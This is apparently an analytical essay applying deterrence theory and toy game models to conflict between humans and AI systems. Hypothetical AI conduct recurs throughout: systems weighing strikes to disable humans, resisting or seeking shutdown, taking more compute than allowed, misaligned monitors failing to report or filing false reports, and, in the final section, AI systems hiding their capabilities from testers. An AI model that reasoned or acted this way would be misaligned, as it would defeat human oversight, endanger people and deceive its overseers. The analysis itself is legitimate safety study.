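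Conitzer considers an exception in which shutdown is the system's main goal. He imagines the AI inside two enclosures, an outer one as strong as possible and a deliberately weaker inner one, with an off switch between them. A system too weak to break out of the inner enclosure would work on useful tasks as its second-best option. One strong enough to be dangerous would break out and immediately switch itself off.

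The threat of a shutdown would not deter such a system, since it wants to be shut down. If it could not reach its own switch, it might attack humans to make them disable it. Conitzer's design makes the switch easy to reach in order to avoid this kind of behavior, but he warns that a badly specified goal could lead an AI to shut itself down by blowing up the world. The AI might also create other powerful AI systems first, to make sure that the shutdown succeeded.

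Indifference to shutdown is enough to weaken deterrence. In the small model, let *u* be what the AI gets when humans disable it, which has been 0 until now. At *s* = 0.5, a strike on humans who are waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × *u*, which exceeds the 100 from peace when *u* is above 80. An AI that did not care whether it was running would value shutdown at 100, the same as peace, so it would expect 110 from a strike.

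Copies and successors could also weaken the threat of shutdown for an AI that cares only about its goals. Russell's machine avoids shutdown so that the coffee gets fetched. If it expects another system to fetch the coffee, it has much less reason to avoid shutdown. Humans could then deter it only by threatening the goal itself, for instance by retraining its successors or denying them computers.

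An AI that doesn't mind being disabled also has less reason to attack out of fear. With *u* = 0 and *s* = 0.5, an AI that expects a human strike gains 30 by striking too. With *u* = 90, the gain falls to 7.5. Such a system might be quite safe if it had nothing to gain from disabling humans, but its restraint would then come from its goals, and the human switch would contribute little.

### Small violations under a large threat

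A threat that prevents total attack may not prevent smaller disputes, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox. According to *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, nuclear rivals that are stable because each is vulnerable to the other may have more conflict at lower levels. Kroenig and Trager trace a clear statement of the idea to the military writer Liddell Hart in 1956. It later became associated with Glenn Snyder, who discussed it in 1965 without using the name. During the Cold War, American strategists worried that a secure nuclear balance would leave the Soviet Union free to invade Western Europe.

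In Kroenig and Trager's model, two states first decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, both decide at the same time whether to launch nuclear weapons. When one state has a strong reason to launch first, both know that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. When both can retaliate after a nuclear attack, a conventional war is less likely to turn nuclear, so a dissatisfied state may risk starting one.

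They then tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. A militarised dispute was 950% more likely under a stable balance than under an unstable one. This fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. There were only 46 disputes, which included threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The main test counted a balance as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory, but this does not show that its weapons would have survived a first strike.

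A small violation might be an AI system taking more computing power than its owner allows, or a company quietly deleting a few copies of the system that it had promised to keep. Suppose each violation takes 5 of the victim's 100 points. At *s* = 0.5, an all-out strike in response is worth only 60 points, so a victim left with 95 would rather accept the loss. Eight violations would leave the victim with 60 points, the same as it would get from a strike. After a ninth, it would have 55 and would do better to attack.

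This lets the violator keep taking a little more, but it may not know where the victim's limit lies and could cross it by accident. A threat of a small penalty, such as a one-day pause or a temporary cut in computing power, would be easier to believe than a threat of destruction. But the two sides would need to agree, or at least understand, that the penalty was not the start of a larger attack.

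### When states threaten each other's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to a different conflict, in which states target each other's AI projects. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a system's training to physical attacks on data centres. The rivals have reason to act whether they expect the state to lose control of its AI or to keep control and use it against them. Because sabotage is relatively easy, Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

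Although the name recalls mutual assured destruction, rivals would sabotage a project before it succeeded, while they could still stop it. The arrangement depends on AI projects remaining easy to disrupt, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that the enemy cannot destroy. A state that moved its computers to hidden or heavily protected sites would weaken the arrangement. If it worked, it would give a state that waits a way to stop one that does not, which Tan finds missing from the AGI race.

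The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to keep a rival from getting it. The incentive is especially strong when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They use this danger to argue against racing, but it applies to sabotage too. A state may see the bombing of its data centre as the start of a war, and saboteurs who think a cyberattack has failed may turn to missiles.

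Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs careful maintenance. They propose that states communicate clear escalation ladders (sequences of responses from mild to severe), build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. These measures would reduce deaths from an attack and the chance that one side misreads the other. They would do less to settle disagreement over when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognise, a training run that crosses that line may look much like the one before it.

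Under this arrangement, an AI system with goals of its own could keep the peace with its owner and still lose everything to foreign saboteurs trying to stop the owner.

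## How do shared dependencies change the threat?

In the small model so far, a victim that can still retaliate always does. This is doubtful when the two sides have shared dependencies, meaning systems that both need and that a strike or retaliation would damage, such as power grids, data centres or communication networks. An AI system that disables humans by bringing down a grid may cut off its own electricity. Humans who respond by destroying data centres may lose the hospital records, payment systems and water controls that still run on them.

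A shared dependency has two opposite effects. It makes a first strike less profitable, because the attacker damages something it needs, which lowers *w*. It also makes retaliation less believable, because the victim would be damaging something it needs. This lowers *r*, the chance that a victim still able to retaliate does so.

### The condition for peace

A striker can escape punishment in two ways. With probability *s*, the strike destroys the victim's power to retaliate. Otherwise the victim keeps that power but chooses not to use it, with probability 1 − *r*. The total chance of escape is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − *s*) × *r*. A striker that escapes gets *w* and one that doesn't gets 0, so peace is an equilibrium only if

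*w* × [1 − (1 − *s*) × *r*] ≤ *v*.

Let *v* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, again as an illustration. With *w* = 120 and *r* = 0.5, the striker has a 75% chance of escape, so a strike is worth 90, which is less than *v*, and peace holds. Now suppose the two sides share a power grid. A strike would damage it, which lowers *w* to 110, and the victim becomes so reluctant to damage it further that *r* falls to 0.1. A strike is then worth 110 × 0.95 = 104.5, and peace fails. If the two sides depend on the grid so heavily that *w* falls to 95, peace holds without any threat, because even a strike that is certain to succeed is worth only 95.

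A simple model of the victim's choice shows how *r* could fall this far. Suppose the survivors of a strike still have services that run on the shared system, and would lose them by retaliating. They would also gain something from retaliating, such as revenge or protection from a second attack. The attacker doesn't know how much they value that gain, and considers any value from 0 to 20 points equally likely. It therefore expects them to retaliate half the time if the services are worth 10 points to them, but only 10% of the time if the services are worth 18.

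| Damage to the shared system costs the striker | *w* | Retaliation costs the survivors | *r* | A first strike is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 10 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 115 | 14 | 0.3 | 98 |
| 10 | 110 | 18 | 0.1 | 104.5 |
| 15 | 105 | 22 | 0 | 105 |
| 25 | 95 | 30 | 0 | 95 |

In this example, peace fails when the striker would lose between about 7 and 20 points from the damage. Two sides that are becoming more dependent on each other would have to pass through this range before dependence alone could keep the peace.

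The dangerous range exists because the threat of retaliation disappears before the prize has shrunk enough to deter a strike. If the 10 points of damage to the striker raised the survivors' loss only from 10 to 12, *r* would be 0.4 and a strike would be worth 88, less than the 90 it was worth without the shared system. Moderate dependence would then make peace safer.

The result also depends on what each side's weapon damages. An AI system that seized control of the data centres intact would keep the full prize of 120, while humans could retaliate only by destroying machines they still needed. With *r* at 0.1, its strike would be worth 114. If humans could instead cut off only the attacking system, *r* might stay at 0.5. A strike that did the attacker 10 points of damage would then be worth only 82.5.

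Finally, the example keeps the value of peace at 100, although two sides usually share a system because it benefits them. If the grid raised the value of peace to 105, peace would be worth slightly more than a strike, at 104.5, and would hold even under moderate dependence.

### Does trade prevent war?

Political scientists have long argued over whether countries that depend on each other are less likely to fight. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Keohane and Nye distinguished two kinds of dependence. They called a country sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before it can adjust, and vulnerable if it would still suffer after adjusting. A data centre with no backup generators is sensitive to a power cut, but not very vulnerable if its owner can soon buy electricity elsewhere.

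This distinction is a reason to think *r* may fall faster than *w*. An attacker chooses when to strike and can arrange substitutes in advance, so only the losses it cannot avoid will restrain it. The victim has to decide right after the attack whether to retaliate, before it has had time to replace anything.

Nye returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), where he described "entanglement" as a form of deterrence. Two countries are entangled when a successful attack by one on the other would also seriously harm the attacker. This can restrain an attacker even when it faces no defence or retaliation, as in the model's case of strong dependence. It also works when the victim cannot identify the attacker, a common problem with cyberattacks, because the attacker is harmed either way.

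In Nye's main example, from 2009, China's army proposed that the government sell off part of its huge dollar reserves to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China itself would lose heavily from such a sale, and the government sided with the bank. Nye adds that entanglement might do little to restrain North Korea, which has few ties to the world economy.

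The dollar case also illustrates the second effect of dependence. China considered punishing the United States for a past action but held back because of the losses it would itself suffer. Nye reports similar reluctance among companies whose trade secrets foreign hackers had stolen. Some feared reprisals if their government imposed penalties, and decided it was cheaper to accept the theft.

Critics of the idea that trade prevents war point to 1914, when Europe's economies were closely connected. Nye replies that most European leaders expected a short war with limited losses, and that the German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian emperors would probably not have fought if they had foreseen losing their thrones. His explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for relying on dependence. In the model, a side that overestimates *w* will strike even when the true value is 95. An AI system or a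 government that wrongly believed it could quickly repair a grid might make the same mistake.

Dependence restrains a side only while it expects its supplies to continue. Trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941. Nye attributes the attack partly to an American embargo on exports to Japan, which made Japanese leaders fear that their country would be strangled if they did not take a risk. In the model, this fear lowers the value of peace. A strike worth 90 is unattractive when peace is worth 100, but becomes attractive if one side expects the other to restrict its supplies until peace is worth only 80.

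These cases show that leaders sometimes take dependence into account and sometimes misjudge it or fight anyway. There are too few cases to show how often trade prevents war.

### When one side controls the network

Dependence may also be less mutual than it looks. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. New participants usually connect to whichever hub already has the most users, and then find it hard to leave on their own. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (what they call the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network.

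Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as more hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman think the imbalances last, and give the example of SWIFT, a messaging service that banks around the world use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies can use it to gather information and to exclude other countries, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions needed to cut another country off. Control of a hub is therefore useful only to a government with the authority to use it.

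A chokepoint differs from the shared grid in the model because its owner can cut off one user and keep the network running for everyone else. If a cloud company can close one AI system's account without shutting down its data centres, it has little reason to hesitate to do so, and *r* can stay high. But a chokepoint can also let its owner strike first with little harm to itself. If the owner's services would continue, *w* stays close to 120, and the other side has good reason to fear an attack. An AI system that controlled a grid's distribution software would have the same advantage over the people who depended on the grid.

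### Threats that leave something to chance

A side that would suffer from its own retaliation needs another way to make the threat believable. Schelling suggested that it could threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker may doubt that the driver would deliberately kill them both, but at that speed they might crash anyway.

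This works only if the driver can accept some level of danger for a short time. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. Humans who can retaliate only by destroying a grid they need face the same problem. They might do better to respond to a violation by running the grid with less spare capacity, so that each hour brings a small risk of a blackout for both sides. They could restore the spare capacity once the violation stopped.

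A threat of this kind can also remain credible after someone ignores it. If somebody threatens certain destruction and then does nothing, others will doubt the next threat. But if the threat was a 5% risk of disaster and no disaster followed, the risk may still have been real, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

The model gives the smallest chance of retaliation that would keep the peace:

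*r* = (1 − *v*/*w*) / (1 − *s*).

With *v* = 100, *w* = 110 and *s* = 0.5, this is about 18%. So a victim that would choose to retaliate only 10% of the time doesn't need a mechanism that guarantees retaliation. One that made retaliation 20% likely would lower the value of a strike from 104.5 to 99.

Schelling wanted to keep the risk small because threats can misfire. A watchdog fierce enough to deter burglars may also bite innocent visitors. Suppose a device certain to retaliate after an attack has a 5% chance each year of going off by mistake, and that this chance is proportional to *r*. A device with a 20% chance of retaliating would then have a 1% chance of misfiring each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident would be about 40% for the first device and 10% for the second.

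The risk of accidents also makes peace less valuable to the side under threat. If the payoffs cover one year, a 1% chance of losing everything lowers the value of peace from 100 to 99, which equals the value of a strike when *r* is 20%. Raising *r* to 25% would lower the value of a strike to about 96 and the value of peace to just under 99, so peace would be worth slightly more. A threat can therefore be too weak to deter an attack, or so prone to accidents that it gives the other side a reason to attack.

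The threat also works only if the target cannot remove the risk. An AI system that could stabilise the grid by itself would have no reason to fear a blackout. It might also judge the danger better than the human operators, and so be more willing to wait for them to give in.

### Automatic retaliation

A side can also make retaliation believable by taking the decision away from survivors who might hesitate. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that the Soviet Union had built a secret system that could launch thousands of nuclear warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders. He wrote that the Soviets exercised it on 13 November 1984, in what looked like an ordinary test of two long-range missiles. Later accounts of the system, known as Perimeter, describe it as semi-automatic, with people still involved in the decision.

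A secret system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but Perimeter may have had another purpose. WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Russian sources said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who thinks an attack is coming may want to launch before the missiles arrive and destroy the chance to respond. If retaliation is certain anyway, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This would explain why the Soviets saw some use in a system they kept secret, although it rests on what two people said long afterwards.

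In the model, a fully automatic device would raise *r* to 1 if it survived the strike whenever the victim's other weapons did. With moderate dependence, this would reduce the value of a strike from 104.5 to 55. The restraint that Perimeter's defenders describe could also help humans, since officials with a reliable automatic response would have less reason to shut down an AI system at the first sign of trouble.

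Nobody can call off an automatic retaliation that starts by mistake, and a shared dependency makes mistakes more likely. An ordinary power failure that cut the commanders' communications could set off a device that treats their silence as a sign of attack. The device would then destroy more of the system that both sides needed. Keeping a person in the decision reduces this danger, but it brings back the doubt about whether anyone would retaliate, because that person may not want to lose the shared system either.

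### Enforcers that share the flaw

Humans might instead leave enforcement to other AI systems, which could notice violations faster and might be more willing to punish them. But the monitors may have the same fault as the systems they watch. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines this problem using a population of AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share *x* of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources.

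An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − *x* of its resources, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − *σq* on average. If *σq* is less than *x*, misaligned variants keep more and spread even when they start out rare. If *x* = 0.2, *σ* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, misaligned variants keep 60% on average and aligned variants keep 80%, so the misaligned ones die out.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing, so the detection rate falls as misaligned variants become more common.

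| Misaligned share of the population | Detection rate | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 90% | 80% |

The misaligned variants die out if their share is below 50% and take over if it is above. Mohseni's general formula for this tipping point is 1 − *x*/(*σq*), where *q* is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. The more aligned variants leave to humans, the lower the tipping point. If they left 30% instead of 20%, it would fall from 50% to 25%.

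The assumption that misaligned monitors detect nothing may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that could report one another in three simulated settings. In a fishing simulation, even misaligned agents mostly filed accurate reports, because agents that overfished were using up a stock they all needed. In the social and chatbot simulations, misaligned agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the others. This abuse was a side effect of training on material that had nothing to do with reporting.

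Either kind of behaviour would move Mohseni's tipping point. If misaligned monitors detected violations half as often as aligned ones, instead of never, misaligned variants in the example could not take over from any starting share below 100%. But suppose misaligned monitors detected nothing and their false reports made aligned variants lose resources, with the loss rising from zero when no monitors were misaligned to 20% when all were. The tipping point would then fall from 50% to about 33%.

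*Interactive Alignment* (2026) finds that punishing monitors that fail to punish others is not a stable remedy in the long run if new variants keep appearing at random, and a simulation at least partly confirmed this. One difficulty is that a group of aligned AI systems that enforced generosity towards humans would have less for itself, whereas many human norms, such as a ban on theft, benefit the group that enforces them.

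The same weakness could affect a kill switch controlled by AI monitors. With *w* = 120 and *s* = 0.5, peace requires *r* to be at least one third. If aligned monitors would retaliate half the time and misaligned ones never would, *r* would fall below that level once more than a third of the monitors were misaligned. The threat would fail well before misaligned variants reached Mohseni's 50% tipping point.

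Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, outside monitors would keep the detection rate at 50%, so misaligned variants would die out even if they started as the majority. But human monitors may find it harder to detect misalignment as AI systems become more capable. They may also work for a company that relies on those systems, which would give them the same reason to avoid a shutdown as anyone else who depends on the systems.

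## Can mistrust cause a strike that neither side wants?

In an assurance game, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. Our examples have mostly assumed that each side either trusts its opponent or is sure of an attack. Real opponents are usually less certain. A side that thinks an attack is possible has to decide how much risk to accept, and it knows its opponent faces the same decision.

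In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether mistrust could drive two rational players into a war that neither wanted. Each might strike only because it feared that the other would strike first out of the same fear. A small initial chance of attack could then grow through what he called a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear increased the other's.

### How much suspicion can peace survive?

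Let us return to the small model with *v* = 100, *w* = 120 and certain retaliation, where a strike is worth *sw* against a waiting opponent and half of that against one that also strikes. Waiting is better as long as the believed chance of an attack is below

(*v* − *sw*) / (*v* − *sw*/2).

| *s* | A strike on a waiting opponent is worth | Waiting is best while the believed chance of attack is below |
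|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 72 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 8% |

These thresholds, like all the model's results, are only illustrations. At *s* = 0.8, peace is still an equilibrium because a strike is worth 96 and peace is worth 100, but a side that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being attacked would strike. Doubts about retaliation also lower the threshold. If *s* is 0.5 but a victim able to retaliate does so only half the time, a strike is worth 90, and the threshold drops from 57% to 18%.

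Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called such a threshold the "critical risk". His formula gives 40% instead of 57% at *s* = 0.5 because he assumed that a side that decides to strike always strikes first. He warned that when the critical risk is low, even a very ambiguous sign of attack can make a strike look rational, and that any warning system sometimes produces such signs.

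Suppose a side initially puts the chance of attack at 5%. Its alarm goes off in 90% of real attacks, but also 10% of the time when nothing is happening. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 32%. A side with *s* = 0.5 should still wait, while a side with *s* = 0.8 should strike, even though about two out of three alarms are false. For an AI system, the alarm might be several of its copies going offline at once, which could be the start of a shutdown or just a power failure.

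Ellsberg used his concept of critical risk to assess a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have been useful in an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American attack.

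### How fear multiplies

Two sides that both prefer peace may still suspect each other, because neither may know what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose each side knows its own *s* but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. There is then about a 13% chance that the other side has an *s* above 0.83 and would gain by striking even a peaceful opponent.

A side with *s* = 0.8 accepts only an 8% risk of attack, so that 13% chance makes it strike too, although it would have kept the peace with an opponent it trusted. Counting every such side raises the chance of attack to 25%. Sides that would have accepted a 13% risk but not 25% then strike as well, and the chance rises to 37%, then 52%, 71% and finally 100%, even though 87% of possible opponents would have preferred peace.

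Fear can also multiply the risk by a modest amount. If *s* could be anything between 0.2 and 0.85, fewer than 3% of opponents would strike regardless, and the chance of attack would settle at about 8%. Fear roughly triples the danger here but does not make war certain, because fewer sides are close to the point where a little more suspicion would make them strike.

Schelling later pointed out that a side could start such a war even if it read its opponent correctly, because it might see that the enemy had misread its intentions and was about to attack by mistake. He also expected accidental war to become more likely in a crisis, when both sides are on alert and each has more reason to react quickly.

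### Almost knowing the same thing

In the cases so far, fear has led to a strike only when there was a real chance that the other side wanted to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that much less may be enough. Peace can break down even when both sides would gain from keeping it and have almost exactly the same information.

Suppose *s* is 0.6, so that a strike is worth 72 against a waiting opponent and 36 against one that also strikes. Peace is worth 100, but neither side knows the exact value. Each makes its own estimate, which may be wrong by up to 1 point. Before making their estimates, both sides think peace could be worth much more or much less than 100.

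1. A side whose estimate is below 71 knows that peace is worth less than 72. It strikes whatever it expects the other to do.
2. A side with a slightly higher estimate thinks the other's estimate is about as likely to be below its own as above it. It therefore sees roughly an even chance of attack. Waiting is then worth about 36 and striking about 54, so it strikes as well.
3. A side with an estimate slightly higher again now faces the same problem, and it strikes too. The reasoning continues upwards in this way.
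4. It stops only when peace is valuable enough to justify waiting despite an even chance of attack. Half its value then has to be at least 54, so peace has to be worth 108.

Since peace is worth only 100, both sides strike. If *s* were 0.5, the same process would stop at 90, and peace would survive.

A side that values peace at 100 still has reason to care what it would do at 71, because the other side's estimate could be 98, in which case the other side might think the first side's estimate is 96, and so on. After 15 such steps the chain reaches 70, where striking is best whatever the other side does. With smaller errors, the chain takes more steps but still reaches 70.

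Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish two incentives to attack. The predatory incentive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. The preemptive incentive is the gain from striking back at once, instead of waiting, when the opponent attacks. When both sides know all the payoffs, only the predatory incentive decides whether peace can last. When their information differs even slightly, both incentives matter. Peace between equally strong sides then survives only if each would lose more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it would gain by preempting an aggressive one. At *s* = 0.6, each side would lose 28 and gain 36, so peace fails. In the small model, peace requires *s* to be below about 0.56, instead of the 0.83 that applies when both sides know all the payoffs. A side's suspicion threshold also passes 50% at about 0.56.

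The proof assumes that both sides can follow the chain of reasoning to its end, however long it is. People may stop after a few steps and simply trust each other, which laboratory tests can examine. An AI system might follow the chain further than a person would. Better reasoning could then make peace harder to keep, unless both sides could see the same facts and see that the other saw them.

### Larger and unequal arsenals

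In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, more weapons on both sides always help to keep the peace when both sides have complete information, because they make war worse even for the side that starts it. But when the two sides have slightly different information, more weapons can also make war more likely. The table gives an example in which peace is worth 100.

| Weapons on both sides | Striking first | Both strike | Being struck | Peace must be worth, with complete information | Peace must be worth, with slightly different information |
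|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| More | 55 | 25 | −25 | 55 | 105 |
| Overwhelming | −90 | −95 | −100 | −90 | −85 |

The last column adds the first two payoffs and subtracts the third. In the middle row, war has become worse for everyone, most of all for the side that waits and is struck. Fear therefore gives each side more reason to strike, and a peace worth 100 no longer survives. In the last row, war ruins both sides whoever starts it, so neither side gains by striking first.

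Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They don't test this against data. A weapon that let an AI system lock humans out of their own networks, or let humans freeze every copy of a system at once, would resemble the middle row if it left the attacker largely unharmed.

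Unequal strength can also help preserve peace. For two unequal sides, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition for peace is that the two suspicion thresholds add up to more than 100%. Two sides with *s* = 0.6 have thresholds of 44% each, so peace fails. If one side's *s* rises to 0.8 and the other's falls to 0.1, their thresholds are 8% and 94%, which total just over 100%, so peace survives. The weaker side has so little to gain from a strike that it will wait even if it is very suspicious, and the stronger side knows this.

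However, the stronger side must still prefer peace, so Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that the weaker side has to keep enough weapons to deter an attack. This suggests that a clear human advantage over AI could be safer than equality, as long as it isn't so large that humans would gain by striking first.

They also study peacekeepers who arrive some time after a war has started. With complete information, late help makes war more likely, because the attacker can expect a shorter war. When fear matters, late help can also prevent war by making being attacked less terrible. In the small model at *s* = 0.6, an outside organisation with a secure backup might guarantee 20 points to any side that was disabled without having struck. The value peace must have would then fall from 108 to 88, and peace would survive. If the guarantee also covered attackers, the required value would rise to 110.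 The organisation would therefore have to work out who struck first, which could be difficult after an exchange lasting a few seconds.

### Can the two sides reassure each other?

The simplest remedy for mistrust is to talk. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. In 2004, Baliga and Sjöström studied cheap talk in a model where doubts about the other side's type spread by contagion, much as in the example above. They found that if committed aggressors are rare enough, talking can make an arms race very unlikely even when it would otherwise be certain.

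A peaceful message is harder to believe when aggressors are more common. At *s* = 0.5, a side that plans to strike expects 60 if its opponent waits and 30 if its opponent also strikes, so it has as much reason to sound peaceful as a side that intends to wait.

A side could instead make a gesture that an aggressor would not want to copy. Suppose an observer will wait if the other side makes the gesture and strike if it does not. A peaceful side with *s* = 0.5 then gets 100 with the gesture and 30 without it, so it will give up as many as 70 points to make it. An aggressor with *s* = 0.9 gets 108 with the gesture, because it will attack its waiting opponent, and 54 without it, so it will give up at most 54. A gesture that requires giving up 60 points therefore identifies the peaceful side, but both sides would make one that requires only 10.

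Sixty points is a lot to give up, but some gestures require an aggressor to give up much more than a peaceful side. An AI system that never meant to attack would lose little by reporting a security gap it could have used to do so. Humans could similarly give up a tool for deleting every copy of a system at once while keeping one for pausing it. The other side would need some way to check that no second gap or deletion tool remained. Each side would also have to keep enough power to retaliate, or its gesture might tempt the other to attack.

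### What humans and AI might misjudge

Goldstein argues that humans and AI would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not predict its chance of winning a war. Such a war might be fought over information and control of networks, with new methods. Biological weapons could kill people and leave computers untouched. AI systems can behave in unexpected ways in new situations, and even their developers understand little of how they reach decisions. Human rivals have often fought each other before and can learn from the results, but humans and AI have no such history.

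An optimist could reply that uncertainty need not lead to disagreement. If neither side knows who would win, both may put the odds at about even and make a deal. Goldstein accepts that this could happen, but gives three reasons why it might not. Humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may assume AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them. Finally, each side has a reason to bluff about its strength, and a bluff is harder to expose when nobody can measure that strength well.

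In the bargaining model, if war would destroy 20% of the pot, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 125% to rule out a deal. Two sides that each put their chances at 60% can still agree, but at 65% they cannot. If war would destroy more than half of the pot, optimism about winning cannot rule out a deal, because even two sides that were both certain of victory would each expect less than half of the pot from war.

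The optimist's reply is therefore strongest when both sides understand that a war would be extremely destructive. It does not apply to people who expect no resistance, because they overlook both the destruction and the risk of losing.

A bargaining range also does not remove the fear of a surprise attack. If both sides in the small model agree that *s* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, a strike is worth 60 on average, the same as if they knew that *s* was 0.5, and peace survives. Shared uncertainty does no harm here, and slightly different estimates would do little. But if their best estimate of *s* were between 0.56 and 0.83, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's argument would apply, and even tiny differences between their estimates could end the peace. The optimistic case would then require both sides to know almost exactly the same things and to be sure that they did.

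Goldstein recommends better tests of the capabilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems reach decisions, and war games that involve AI. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence as humans do, which could bring the two sides' estimates closer. However, two sides that reason alike can still disagree if one has information the other lacks.

### Where would a war stop?

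Mistrust could also make a limited conflict spread. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game with these payoffs:

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AI 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | Humans 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

With these payoffs, restraint is a side's best choice as long as it puts the chance of total war below 50%. The two thresholds add up to exactly 100%, so if escalating first brought any further advantage, small differences in information would be enough to end restraint.

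Human enemies can often settle on limits without discussing them, because some limits stand out. Schelling called these focal points. If several people are offered a prize for all choosing the same whole number above zero without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline, a national border or the first use of nuclear weapons can work the same way. Each side can see when the other has crossed the line, and can usually respond in kind.

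Goldstein thinks many of these lines would be missing between humans and AI. A general-purpose AI system could take part in a war at any time, so there might be no AI civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. AI systems might have no cities or territory. Many of their data centres could be inside human cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing people. Under tit for tat, each side does to the other what was just done to it, which requires some idea of what counts as the same act.

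He proposes creating the missing similarities. Designers could separate civilian from military AI systems, and governments could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. The two sides could also publish "price lists" that matched each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from a 1955 article by Szilard. A price list would make the response to each attack clear in advance, but it would work only if both sides thought the prices were roughly fair. An AI system with backups elsewhere might care little about losing one cluster.

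Both sides may also be able to use a limit that Goldstein does not discuss, which is to avoid damage that cannot be undone. Humans would respect it by pausing an AI system instead of deleting it, and the system would respect it by disrupting services without killing anyone. This limit fairly closely matches what each side would most want to protect. But a power cut can kill hospital patients, and a system has no guarantee that anyone will restart it after a pause.

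### Why an aligned AI might hide what it can do

Better tests would reduce mistrust only if AI systems did not try to mislead the testers. Mohseni shows why even an aligned system might try to mislead them. In his model, an AI has either low or high capability and is either aligned or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable AI can hide its capability, but doing so lowers its payoff and may be detected. Humans see the test result and then decide whether to let the AI continue or halt it.

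In an illustration with added numbers, continuing with an AI of low capability is worth 20 to humans. Continuing with a highly capable one is worth 100 if it is aligned and −300 if it is not, and 40% of AIs are misaligned. A highly capable AI is then worth −60 to humans on average, so they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. An AI's payoff is 100 if it continues and 0 if humans halt it. Hiding its capability reduces its payoff by 10 and succeeds half the time.

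An aligned AI that shows its capability gets a payoff of 0, because humans cannot tell that it is aligned. If it hides, it expects at least 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. A misaligned AI also expects 40 from hiding, so both hide. Catching an AI hiding its capability is therefore no evidence of misalignment in this model, and the chance that the AI is misaligned stays at 40%, as it was before the test.

The result needs several conditions:

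- Humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, since they could not tell whether it was aligned.
- Capability and alignment are independent.
- Hiding costs an AI less than it can expect to gain from being allowed to continue.
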